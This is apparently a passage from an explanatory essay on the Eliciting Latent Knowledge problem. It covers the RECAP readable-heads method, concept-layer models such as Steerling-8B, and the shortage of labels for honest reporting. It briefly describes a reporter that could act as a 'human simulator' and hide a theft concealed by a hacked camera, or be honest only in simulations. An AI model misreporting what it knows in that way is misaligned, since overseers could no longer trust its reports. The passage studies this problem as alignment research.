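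One suggestion at the time was to reward the predictor for internal workings that researchers found easy to interpret. One objection was that the predictor might develop neurons that looked interesting but had no connection to its predictions. RECAP's readable but barely used content comes close to this. But RECAP lets the predictor compute in any way as long as the chosen facts stay readable, which may be why the tradeoff can be so small.

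The formal problem statement by Christiano and colleagues allows changes to the predictor's training if the new procedure uses a similar amount of computation and the finished model runs in similar time and does about as well at its original task. RECAP with 64 words seems to meet these conditions for Pythia-160M. The version with 512 words is harder to defend, since a competitor could leave out the heads and get a noticeably better predictor.

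Larger models may have more room for readable facts, but Dingeto did not test any. The best evidence on scale comes from a different method. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs trained models with a layer of human concepts just before the output. An automatic system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, and a separate channel carried information that the concepts did not cover. The researchers found a small penalty that stayed constant across a thousandfold range of training compute. As scale increased, the models' internal representations matched the concepts better.

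Their largest model, Steerling-8B, scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Because the models also differed in other ways, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the concept layer. The comparison between models with and without the layer is better evidence that the performance loss from readable concepts can stay small as models grow, though it does not show that the loss from RECAP would.

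Even if heads took few resources to train, they would still need labels. Dingeto trained heads on facts that a program could read from the text, and Madsen and colleagues used labels for what documents contained. Nobody has such labels for a theft hidden by a hacked camera, so a head trained for the vault could still become a human simulator.

Some contest entrants proposed getting the missing labels from simulations, where developers know what happened. The Alignment Research Center objected that simulations realistic enough for this would be extremely hard to build. A predictor trained only in simulations would probably perform worse than one trained on real-world data. Training on both would avoid that disadvantage, but a reporter that was honest in the simulations might not be honest outside them.
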